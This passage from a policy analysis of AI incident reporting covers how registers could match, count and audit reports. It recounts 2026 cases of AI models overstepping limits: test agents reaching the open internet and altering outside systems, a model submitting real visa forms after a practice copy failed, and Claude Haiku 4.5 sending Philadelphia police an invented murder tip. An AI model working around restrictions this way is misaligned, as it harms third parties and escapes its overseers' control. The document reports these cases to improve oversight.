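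The companies gave slightly different explanations. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between itself and its contractor, and promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular told NPR (2026) that Meta's incident was the same kind as Anthropic's. It also stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

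Before 23 July, a register would have shown none of this. Neither Anthropic nor two of the victims had found the incidents, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines were online. From 27 July, Irregular knew that one client's models had reached the open internet from its test environment, and it knew who its other clients were. A regulator with a list of which contractor tests which developer could have asked all of Irregular's clients to search their records that week.

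This would have gained at most nine days for Meta, and could have gained up to 54 for Google, depending on when Google found out. Google may have known since the summer and been slow to publish, or it may have learned only in September, in which case an official request in July might have led it to look earlier. No routine filing described so far requires a contractor to list its clients, so a regulator would have needed a new rule or a contractor willing to name them.

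Public databases connected the incidents only after the companies had spoken publicly about them. By 10 August, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, linked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta through Irregular. The entry did not include Google, although Google's incident was already about three months old.

The same monitor also seems to have recorded Meta's incident twice on 6 August. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes the model altering another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records that no damage occurred. An AI system wrote both summaries. Anyone counting entries would find three that mention the incident, with two accounts of the harm. Meta could have clarified which account was right,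 but NPR reports that it declined to give further details of what its model had done.

Anthropic's own count turned out to be wrong. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company came across a set that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January, with the same contractor. Anthropic's later assessment describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar severity. (The assessment leaves out another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests of Claude.)

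The January incident came at least two months before the others that Anthropic found, and about four months before Google's. If someone at Irregular or Anthropic had read the logs in January, noticed the incident and closed the connection, some of the later cases might not have happened.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. The later assessment concludes that the models dismissed considerable evidence that their targets were real, and behaved recklessly. Anthropic regretted making strong claims so early, which it attributed to wanting to disclose quickly. A register that kept only each company's first report would have recorded the wrong number of incidents and the wrong cause.

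Politicians objected mainly to how little the companies had told the government. In September, Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not answered his questions about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits and whether it had told any government body. He also doubted that Anthropic would have found the incidents without OpenAI's example. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations before something more serious happened.

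### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by August and notified Australia in September. Only the months are known, so OpenAI may have waited between one and 60 days. It may have needed some of that time to work out what the agents had done.

A register would have been no use between June and August, because there was no report to put in it. From August onwards the problem was late notice. OpenAI held the relevant information, and there was no second report to match it with. If OpenAI had been required to report promptly to a register, Australian officials could have found out in August, but only if they ran the register or its keeper, in Brussels or Sacramento for example, had agreed to pass on reports about victims abroad.

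### Visa forms and a police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

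In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

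In its report, Anthropic attributed most of the behaviours to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, adds that the company was changing its training to make this less likely. The instructions also left a gap, barring the model from logging in, creating accounts or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). Anthropic said the incidents had little real-world effect.

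The police objected more to the delay than to the tip itself, which their website had marked as spam and never passed to investigators. Their statement called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. This combines two delays with different causes, since Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 days and then took another nine days to tell the police.

Nobody could have filed a report during the first 72 days. The police had the tip in their records but had no reason to think a machine had written it, and Anthropic had not examined its record of the test. The State Department was probably in a similar position to the police, with incomplete applications that looked like any others. A register would not have connected these records, because it collects reports, and no official would search every government inbox for text that might have come from a model.

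Reporting could have helped more with the visa forms, which date from May and August. Recognising the problem in May might have prevented the August applications. It is unclear when Anthropic detected the forms, so we cannot tell how much of the delay came from slow detection. A register should therefore ask for the date of detection as well as the date of the event.

### Where the time went

Each delay below is the difference between dates in the first table. It is a range where a source gives only the month. Where a case contains several events, the delay is measured from the earliest.

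| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | 182–242 days | Unclear | 7–9 months |
| Google's test incident | Unclear | Unclear | About 111–141 days |
| Medicare portal | 32–91 days | 1–60 days | Unclear |
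| Visa forms | Unclear | Unclear | 131–161 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |

Most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about the false tip, at least 85 of 88 days in Anthropic's April incident, and 8 of 9 days in the Hugging Face incident. The Medicare incident may be an exception, because OpenAI may have spent longer deciding what to report than finding the problem. A deadline of 72 hours after detection would have brought the notice to Philadelphia forward by six days, if it covered something as minor as a false tip.

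These figures depend on what each company counts as detection. OpenAI's figure of eight days counts up to the alert of 19 July. If detection means finding that agents had compromised a research server, OpenAI did that on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and its failure was one of judgement. The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay is probably longer than the figures in it.

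A register could still have helped companies find the cases that nobody had detected, by telling them what to look for. OpenAI's publication prompted Anthropic to search its files, and within a day Anthropic found incidents that had been there since the spring. A confidential warning to other developers after OpenAI's discovery of 5 July might have prompted that search up to 16 days earlier. But OpenAI's leaders had not yet recognised the problem in their own company's tests, and the warning would have had to describe it well enough for Anthropic to recognise it in its tests.

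## How can reports about the same model or incident be matched?

OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they were investigating the same attack because their files shared details, such as the name of an OpenAI server. Few pairs of reports will have anything so distinctive in common. The three reports on the payroll leak at operator D give three dates and three names for one model. Officials can match such reports by looking up identifiers, if the companies used any. Otherwise, they have to estimate how likely it is that two reports with similar details concern the same event.

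### What needs an identifier

Developer A has released several versions of its model under the product name "A-5", and cloud B sells one of them, A-5.2, as "a5-feb-b". Customers may also fine-tune a version on their own data, and anyone who downloads a model with published weights can alter it without telling the developer. A regulator therefore needs separate identifiers for companies, model versions, deployments and incidents, and a rule for when each identifier changes.

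| Identifier | Keeps the same number | Gets a new number |
|---|---|---|
| Company | One legal entity under all its trading names | A subsidiary that is a separate legal entity |
| Model version | A-5.2 on A's own service and "a5-feb-b" on cloud B | A-5.1, or a copy of A-5.2 that a customer has fine-tuned |
| Deployment | D's payroll agent, with a dated record of changes | A-5.2 on cloud C, or in use inside A's offices |
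| Incident | All reports on the leak of 3 March | A later leak through the same weakness |

Filters and system prompts are part of the deployment. If B tightens its filter on 6 March, the deployment keeps the same number and a dated entry is added to its record, so officials can still look up which filter was running on 3 March.

A fine-tuned copy should carry the number of the version it came from. Then, if A discovers that A-5.2 obeys instructions hidden in emails, the regulator can list the fine-tuned copies that may have the same weakness. Exact copies of a model have the same digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights, so B could use one to confirm that "a5-feb-b" is A-5.2. But a fingerprint can't link a fine-tuned copy to its original, because changing a single weight produces an unrelated code.

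A register of models could hold these numbers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national registries in which developers would record a frontier model's architecture, size, training data and training computation. To match reports, officials would also need every name under which companies sell the model. The developer could file a list of these names, and each cloud provider could confirm its own entry. China's filing numbers already link applications to models, while New York's register of developers doesn't yet list models.

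*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system in use, such as one chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with the system. If Anthropic's test software had added an ID to every web form it submitted, the State Department could have recognised the visa applications as automated. But an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials is unlikely to identify itself, and a fraudster running a model on his own machine can leave the ID out. IDs would therefore help mostly with accidents at companies that follow the rules.

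Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving reports assign a number to a company's first report of an incident, which the company would then quote in later reports. This links reports from one company, but A, B and D would each file a first report of the payroll leak and each get a different number. A learned of the leak from B. If B had reported first and included its incident number in its notice to A, A could have quoted that number, and officials would have had only D's report left to match.

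Australian rail law lets two or more operators file a joint report on an event that affects them, according to the national rail safety regulator's *Reporting Requirements for Notifiable Occurrences* (ONRSR, 2019). Joint reports prevent duplicates, but they leave the regulator with one agreed account instead of separate accounts to compare.

### A common record

Identifiers have to be recorded on a reporting form, but existing forms and databases collect different information. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) proposed a standard set of fields because some databases hold only broad descriptions of each incident.

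Three newer forms could serve as a starting point. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for the OECD. On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a template for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Sidhu and colleagues drafted the third. The table compares all three with a minimal record for matching and counting. Its EU column follows a summary by the law firm act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

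| Field in the minimal record | OECD framework | EU template | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number | No | Not listed | Yes |
| First, follow-up or final report | No | Not listed | Required |
| Who is reporting | Required | The developer | Required |
| Model name and version | Optional | Model, but version not listed | Required |
| Other companies involved | Optional | Not listed | No separate field |
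| Deployment and its safeguards | Breadth and autonomy, optional | Failed safeguards, in the analysis of causes | Optional |
| Date of event | Optional | Start and end, estimated if necessary | Start and end, marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Date of detection | No | Not listed | Marked known, estimated or unknown |
| Country | Optional | Not listed | No |
| Affected party | Type only, optional | Victim or affected group | Required |
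| Harm | Required | Required | Required |
| Other AI systems involved | Optional | Not listed separately | One set of fields for each system |

The OECD form is the weakest of the three for matching because only seven of its 29 criteria are mandatory, among them a title, a description and the type of harm. Someone could file a valid report on the payroll leak without naming A-5 or giving the date or the country. To choose the criteria, Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidates from four existing sources, kept 10 that appeared in at least three of them, and added 19 to fill gaps.

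This would be easy to fix, because the framework lets authorities make more criteria mandatory. The change could also spread, since the European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting rule for high-risk systems, that it seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible.

The EU template asks for the dates, the harm, the victim and the model, which would often be enough to match reports. But only developers file it, and act legal would have expected it to include a field for the report's status, since each incident produces several reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe Commission fields for a product's number in an EU database, its serial number and its firmware version, which would suit medical devices better than language models.

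Sidhu and colleagues' own form comes closest to the minimal record, but it lacks a field for the cloud provider. A compulsory version field also won't help if D copies "A-5" from its contract because it knows no other name. Any common form should let companies answer "unknown". Otherwise, some will guess, and officials will match reports using those guesses.

### Estimating whether two reports match

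When reports share no identifying number, officials can use probabilistic record linkage, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The method compares two records field by field and gives more weight to agreements that would rarely happen by chance.

For each field, *m* is the probability that two reports on the same event agree, and *u* is the probability that two reports on different events agree. (This *m* is unrelated to the missed events in the earlier formula.) An agreement multiplies the odds of a match by *m/u*, and a disagreement multiplies them by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). With invented values, the multipliers are:

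| Field | *m* | *u* | If the reports agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| Date, to within nine days | 0.8 | 0.05 | × 16 | × 0.21 |
| Affected party | 0.7 | 0.01 | × 70 | × 0.30 |

Officials can often work out *u* by counting. If events are spread evenly over a year, the dates in two unrelated reports will fall within nine days of each other about 5% of the time. If ten versions appear equally often, two unrelated reports will name the same version 10% of the time. *m* is below 1 because companies make mistakes and may not know every fact.

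Take the reports from operator D and cloud B. Suppose the register shows that D's "A-5" and B's "a5-feb-b" were both A-5.2. The dates are two days apart, and both reports name D as the affected company. All three fields agree:

*9 × 16 × 70 = 10,080*

Even evidence this strong leaves some doubt, because most pairs of reports in a large file are unrelated. If 1,000 pairs don't match for every pair that does, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. The evidence raises them to 10,080 to 1,000, or about 10 to 1, so the probability that D and B describe the same leak is about 91%.

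Developer A may not know who D is. If A leaves that field blank, only two fields agree between A's report and D's. Their combined weight is 9 × 16 = 144, so the odds of a match are 144 to 1,000, a probability of about 13%. If A quoted B's incident number, officials could still connect A's report to D's through B's. Such chains need care, because one wrong link can merge two whole groups of reports.

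The affected party also distinguishes a second report of the same leak from a report of a different leak. If an operator on cloud C reports a leak through the same weakness that month, its report may match D's on version and date but differ on the affected party. The multiplier then falls to 144 × 0.30, or about 44, and the probability of a match is about 4%.

Without the register's list of names, reports on the same event would often give different names for the model, so *m* for the model-name field might be only 0.2. Officials could then infer almost nothing from the disagreement between "A-5" and "a5-feb-b", and the probability that D's and B's reports match would drop from 91% to 50%.

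A file of 1,000 reports contains 499,500 pairs. At the same prior odds, about 500 of these pairs are true matches. About 250 of the true matches agree on all three fields, as do about 25 unrelated pairs by chance. An official who accepted only pairs that agree on all three fields would be wrong about one accepted pair in eleven and would miss half the true matches. Missed matches would also inflate any estimate of unreported incidents based on the overlap between lists.

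Fellegi and Sunter therefore used two cut-offs. The system accepts pairs above the upper cut-off and rejects pairs below the lower one, and people check those in between. At 91%, it would be worth calling D before merging the reports.

Multiplying the odds by a separate factor for each field assumes that the fields are independent, which they often aren't. If A releases a faulty version, many unrelated reports may name it within a few weeks. Unrelated reports on the same version might then have a 30% chance of agreeing on the date, instead of 5%. In that case, the date multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and the probability of a match between D and B falls from 91% to 63%. Agreement on a common version is also weaker evidence than agreement on a rare one. If 40% of all reports concern A-5.2, the version field multiplies the odds by 2.25 instead of 9, and the probability is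 72% even if the fields are independent.

A new regulator would have no checked pairs from which to estimate *m* and *u*. It should start with cautious guesses, check many pairs by hand and revise the values.

### Keeping accounts that conflict

Once officials have linked the three reports, they still have three severity ratings for one leak. A safer system keeps every report as it arrived, because choosing one rating and deleting the others would lose the evidence that B saw only a misused account. The system then builds a summary from the reports, and each entry shows who supplied the information and how certain they were.

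Each entry also needs the date the regulator received it, not just the date it describes. Suppose D first reports that 400 employees' details leaked, then corrects this to 430 on 20 March. The summary now shows 430, but anyone reviewing a decision from 10 March can see that officials had the figure of 400 at the time. Anthropic revised both the number and the explanation of its test incidents in 2026. If a regulator had overwritten the July account, it would have lost evidence about how reliable first reports are.

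The system should also record who linked two reports and why, so that officials can undo the link if B's report turns out to concern a different misuse of D's account.

Officials can leave some disagreements in the file. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. If D calls the leak severe and B calls it minor, both ratings are informative. But the date of the theft and the number of employees are matters of fact, so officials should keep asking until they have the correct answers.

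### Counting repeated failures

Three leaks through one weakness in A-5 can count as three incidents or as one. A register that stores causes, events and victims separately can support both counts. It would show one faulty safeguard and three leaks, plus the near miss in A's offices if A disclosed it. An official checking repairs needs the number of faulty safeguards, and one assessing harm needs the number of leaks.

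The regulator still needs a rule for what counts as one event. ONRSR's *Occurrence Data Submission Requirements* tells rail operators to name a main event, the one with the most serious outcome, and then report what led to it and what followed. Under a similar rule, the theft of the bank details would be D's main event, unless it led to something worse. D would report the fraudster's email as a precursor, not as a second incident.

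In the EU, developers can group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, according to act legal. This makes incidents harder to count, because one developer could send a single report covering 20 leaks while another sends a separate report for each of its 20. Grouping saves work for everyone, but the form should include a field for the number of incidents covered.

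Some incidents have no single faulty system. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and pushed up prices without explicit coordination. Each seller could truthfully report that its own software had worked as designed.

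A register should list such an event once, link it to every system involved, and note each system's role. The totals for individual models will then add up to more than the number of events. For example, if A-5 was involved in 70 events and a rival model in 50, and 20 events involved both, the register holds 100 events, but the two models' totals add up to 120.

Incident counts in public databases depend heavily on the counting rule. The OECD's monitor groups news articles in a rolling four-day window, so a later article about an old incident can become a new entry, as Mengesha and colleagues explain. They found 77 entries for 2025 that fitted their definition of self-harm by an American chatbot user. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database files articles under the incident they describe, and held about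 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in October 2025.

### Why counts need a measure of use

Even a perfect count can't show which model is riskier, because models that people use more have more chances to fail. Suppose A-5 and a rival model have the following records for one year:

| | Incidents | Tasks | Incidents per million tasks | Tokens | Incidents per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
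| A-5 | 60 | 30 million | 2 | 300 billion | 0.2 |
| Rival | 12 | 2 million | 6 | 120 billion | 0.1 |

A-5 has five times as many incidents as the rival but a third of the rate per task. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, since the 95% range is about 1.5 to 2.6 incidents per million tasks for A-5 and 3.1 to 10.5 for the rival.

The ranking reverses if the regulator divides by tokens, because the rival uses six times as many tokens per task. Tasks are probably the better measure for agents that update payroll records, since an employer cares how often updates go wrong, not how much text the model produces. But companies would first have to agree on what counts as a task.

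The incidents and the usage must also cover the same deployments. In the earlier example, companies' reports of A-5's daily use added up to 154 billion tokens, while the true total was 125 billion. Dividing by the inflated figure would make every incident rate about a fifth too low. If the regulator used the true total but received no reports of incidents inside A's offices, the rate would again be too low, because the denominator would include internal use but the incident count would leave out internal incidents.

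### Two methods for detecting trends

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted methods that health agencies use to track epidemics. They adjusted incident counts for reporting delays and the amount of use, and for media attention where it appeared to distort the figures. They tried to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

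They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires test operators to report collisions within ten days and file their mileage every year. This gave them a mandatory record to compare with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage. The two sources barely agreed. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly, and their phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

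This is strong evidence against judging trends from press reports, at least for self-driving cars. Incidents also took an average of 170 days to reach the database, so recent months will look safer than they were until the missing reports arrive. But the delay didn't explain the poor match, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a significant correlation.

The evidence for their proposed solution is weaker. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts could determine the phases by combining the database with knowledge of the industry. To show this, they pick out events that coincide with important changes in the official record, such as the arrival and withdrawal of the self-driving car company Cruise. But they picked these events in hindsight, and no independent panel tried the method without seeing the answers. They also found that incidents per mile were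 falling, and took this as a sign that growth in driving accounted for the number of incidents. The decline was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

Mengesha and colleagues applied their comparison of harm with use to conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They again counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

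| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Harm rose while the risk per conversation fell, a combination they call "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they gave that label a weight of 58.6%. They gave 9.8% to "escalating", which means that risk per conversation rises and use does not fall, and the remaining 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

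Most of the evidence for the falling risk comes from OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues took the company's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every major chatbot in both years. They estimated the harmful share from OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations, where undesired responses fell from about 60% to 8% as the company replaced its models. If other chatbots improved less, the risk fell by less than they estimated.

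They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams at all, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. For cyberattacks, developers and cloud providers could give a regulator part of the missing total of attempts by counting the malicious requests that their filters block. The regulator would still know nothing about attackers who run models on their own machines.

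## How can a regulator tell whether a report is true and complete?

After officials match the reports on an incident, they still have to find out whether the reports are true and whether other incidents are missing from the file. An accountant who suspects invented sales picks entries from a company's books and looks for the delivery notes behind them. If she suspects hidden sales, she starts from the delivery notes and looks for the entries, because checking the entries can't reveal a sale that was never entered.

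### Checking the records on the list

Suppose developer A gives a regulator 2,000 records for the year. Each one states which version of A-5 ran in a deployment on a given date and which safeguards were on. Officials can't check them all, so they pick some at random. If a share *f* of the records is false and officials check *n* of them, then

*chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

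If a fraction *f* of the records are false, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains no false ones is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When 2% of the records are false, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, officials need to sample 149 records, or 598 if only 0.5% are false.

If officials checked 149 records and found nothing wrong, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of the records in A's file are false. That could still be nearly 40 records.

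The formula assumes that A neither chooses the sample nor learns of it in advance, and that officials recognise every false record they check. The second assumption is probably too optimistic. If officials recognise only half of the false records, a 2% error rate looks to them like 1%. A sample of 50 then has a 39% chance of revealing a false record, and officials need to check 299 records to raise that chance to 95%.

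A company that wanted to mislead would also concentrate its false statements in certain records. It might falsify only one, by reporting that the safeguard against hidden instructions was working on 3 March, when operator D's payroll data leaked. A random sample of 149 records has a 7% chance of including that one. Officials should therefore check every record related to a serious incident or a very large deployment, and sample the rest.

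Auditors also need records to check the report against. For a deployment on cloud B, these could be B's own platform logs. The only records of A's in-house use may be A's logs, so it matters whether anyone could have edited them. Hoefer notes that the federal incident practices of October 2026 call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a reconstruction of what the agents did. The practices are voluntary, but a developer that follows them gives an auditor much more evidence to check.

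### Finding what the company left out

Suppose A had 50 reportable incidents, reported 40 of them accurately and left out the other 10. None of the submitted records is false, so the formula gives a zero chance of finding a problem, even if officials check all 40.

To find the other ten, officials have to start from a list that A didn't write. Cloud B, for instance, may have sent A 600 notices of suspected misuse during the year. Officials can draw some of those at random and look for each one in A's file. If A left out a fifth of the events behind the notices, a sample of 14 has a 96% chance of including at least one omission. With a larger sample, officials can also estimate the share that A left out. If 12 of 60 are missing, the estimate is 20% of the events that B noticed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%.

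That rate says nothing about events B never noticed. Each starting point has a similar limit:

| Starting record | Omissions it can reveal | Omissions it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's accounts and misuse notices | Deployments and incidents on its marketplace | Anything on the developer's own machines |
| Operators' contracts and complaint files | Unlisted services and versions; failures that users noticed | Failures that nobody complained about |
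| Victims' reports and police files | Break-ins and leaks | Harm that the victim did not trace to AI |
| Evaluation contractors' invoices and job records | Tests missing from the developer's account | Tests that the developer ran itself |
| Developer's raw logs | Internal incidents and near misses | Anything the developer did not log or has deleted |

Of these, only the raw logs can show near misses inside A's offices, but officials must first make sure they have all of the logs. Anthropic's first search of its 2026 test runs covered 141,006 runs and still missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. Serial numbers might have exposed the omission, because a missing batch leaves a gap in the sequence. Comparing the number of runs on file with the number on the contractor's invoices might also have exposed it, but taking a bigger sample from the 141,006 would not have. For training,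 officials can use a similar check called a compute balance, which compares the computing work a developer declares with the capacity of the chips it rented.

Officials could also plant complaints, for example by having 20 volunteers send operators harmless but realistic ones about A-5. If only six reached the regulator, officials would know that most complaints get lost along the way. They can't measure this loss as cleanly from real incidents, because nobody knows how many there were. But planted complaints test only the route from users to the regulator.

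An apparent omission may be a disagreement about the law. A could say that it had read all 12 missing notices and decided that none met the legal definition. The regulator can test that claim only if A kept a record of the events it decided not to report and why. Requiring such a record would probably add little work, and officials could check a sample of the entries, as they would with any other list.

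### Who may look inside a developer

These checks all depend on access. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation can use the model's ordinary interface or deeper access, including to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

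Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For A, which has $6 billion in revenue, 3% is $180 million. A developer can be fined for refusing access or for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the maximum is the same for an omission as for a false statement.

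These powers have two gaps. First, they apply only to the company that provides the model, so the Commission can't use Article 91 to demand cloud B's customer accounts or D's complaint file. It could ask A for every notice that B sent it, though, which would give officials most of the list they need. Second, the articles on general-purpose models don't let the Commission search a developer's offices without warning, so A would know what the Commission was looking for before handing anything over.

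In the United States, state legislators have turned to auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so the first is more than a year away. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, which makes a bad auditor easier to identify, and its 2025 text gave the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it that year, would have had the state designate private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. Developers would have had a reason to volunteer, because certification would have helped them defend themselves in court if their models caused harm. Neither California design gives an auditor the right to see an unwilling developer's files.

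The first auditors to start will be those promised under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The one-page text commits the companies to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

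When the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December, they agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December. By the same date, they are also to announce a process for introducing controls that keep models from entering other systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They committed less firmly to board review, saying only that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

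None of these milestones requires the auditor to test incident reports or to send its findings to the government. Each company also hires its own auditor. An auditor could truthfully conclude that A-5 behaves as A intended without checking whether A's incident list was missing ten entries.

Embedding outside evaluators in a company might be a better way to check that its reports are complete, because they could see near misses, which no outside record covers, as they happen. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. But these are pledges, and a company that grants access voluntarily can narrow it. When OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to review the attack on Hugging Face, it asked them to cover only one week of events.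 Evaluators can look for omissions if they choose which logs to open, but not if they can check only the documents they are given.

Federal agencies can examine some models before release if their developers agree. A June 2026 executive order asks developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities to give the government up to 30 days of access, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order rules out compulsory licensing. Testing may show officials whether a developer has described a model's capabilities accurately, but it can't reveal incidents that happen after release.

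### How much an audit assures

"Audited" can mean different amounts of work. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, in which the auditor says that nothing came to her attention to suggest an error, from reasonable assurance, in which she gathers enough evidence to say that the accounts are right. Limited assurance is cheaper because the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for anything unusual.

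*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a comparable four-level scale for AI companies. Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and level 4 is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. These are sensible starting points for checking safety claims, but a weak basis for saying that a list is complete, because an auditor who spends a few weeks with records the company selected has to trust that the selection was fair.

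*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower task, which is checking whether a company follows its own published safety framework. It describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review, which differ in who does it, what information the reviewer sees and how much the public learns. It also discusses the risks, including security leaks and damage to the company's reputation. If a company's framework said little about recording incidents, the company could pass even a comprehensive review while the regulator's file on it had large gaps.

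Who pays the auditor also matters. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

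AI audits require more judgement than reading a gas meter, so repeat checks would be harder to organise. But under the Accord, the company still selects and pays its auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A regulator could improve on this cheaply by assigning auditors itself, charging developers a fee, and having a second team redo a few audits each year.

The regulator should record how each fact in the combined view was checked, if at all. "Filter on, according to A" is different evidence from "filter on, tested by an auditor whom the regulator assigned", and that difference is lost if the register lists both as "filter on".

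### When silence is cheaper

Officials will never be able to check everything, so much depends on whether companies want to report. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two economists of law at Harvard, modelled this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Someone has already broken a rule and can either confess or wait. If *p* is the chance that the authorities find out and *S* is the penalty when they do, then

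*expected cost of silence = p × S*

If an offender has a 10% chance of being caught and the penalty is $1 million, staying silent costs $100,000 on average. An offender who cares only about cost will therefore confess only if confessing costs less than that.

Kaplow and Shavell propose a fine for confessing that is slightly lower than the expected penalty for staying silent, say $90,000 instead of $100,000. Offenders then confess because it is cheaper. The rule deters almost as well as before, since potential offenders still expect to pay about the same. The authorities save money because they no longer have to investigate people who have come forward. Offenders who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking a larger fine.

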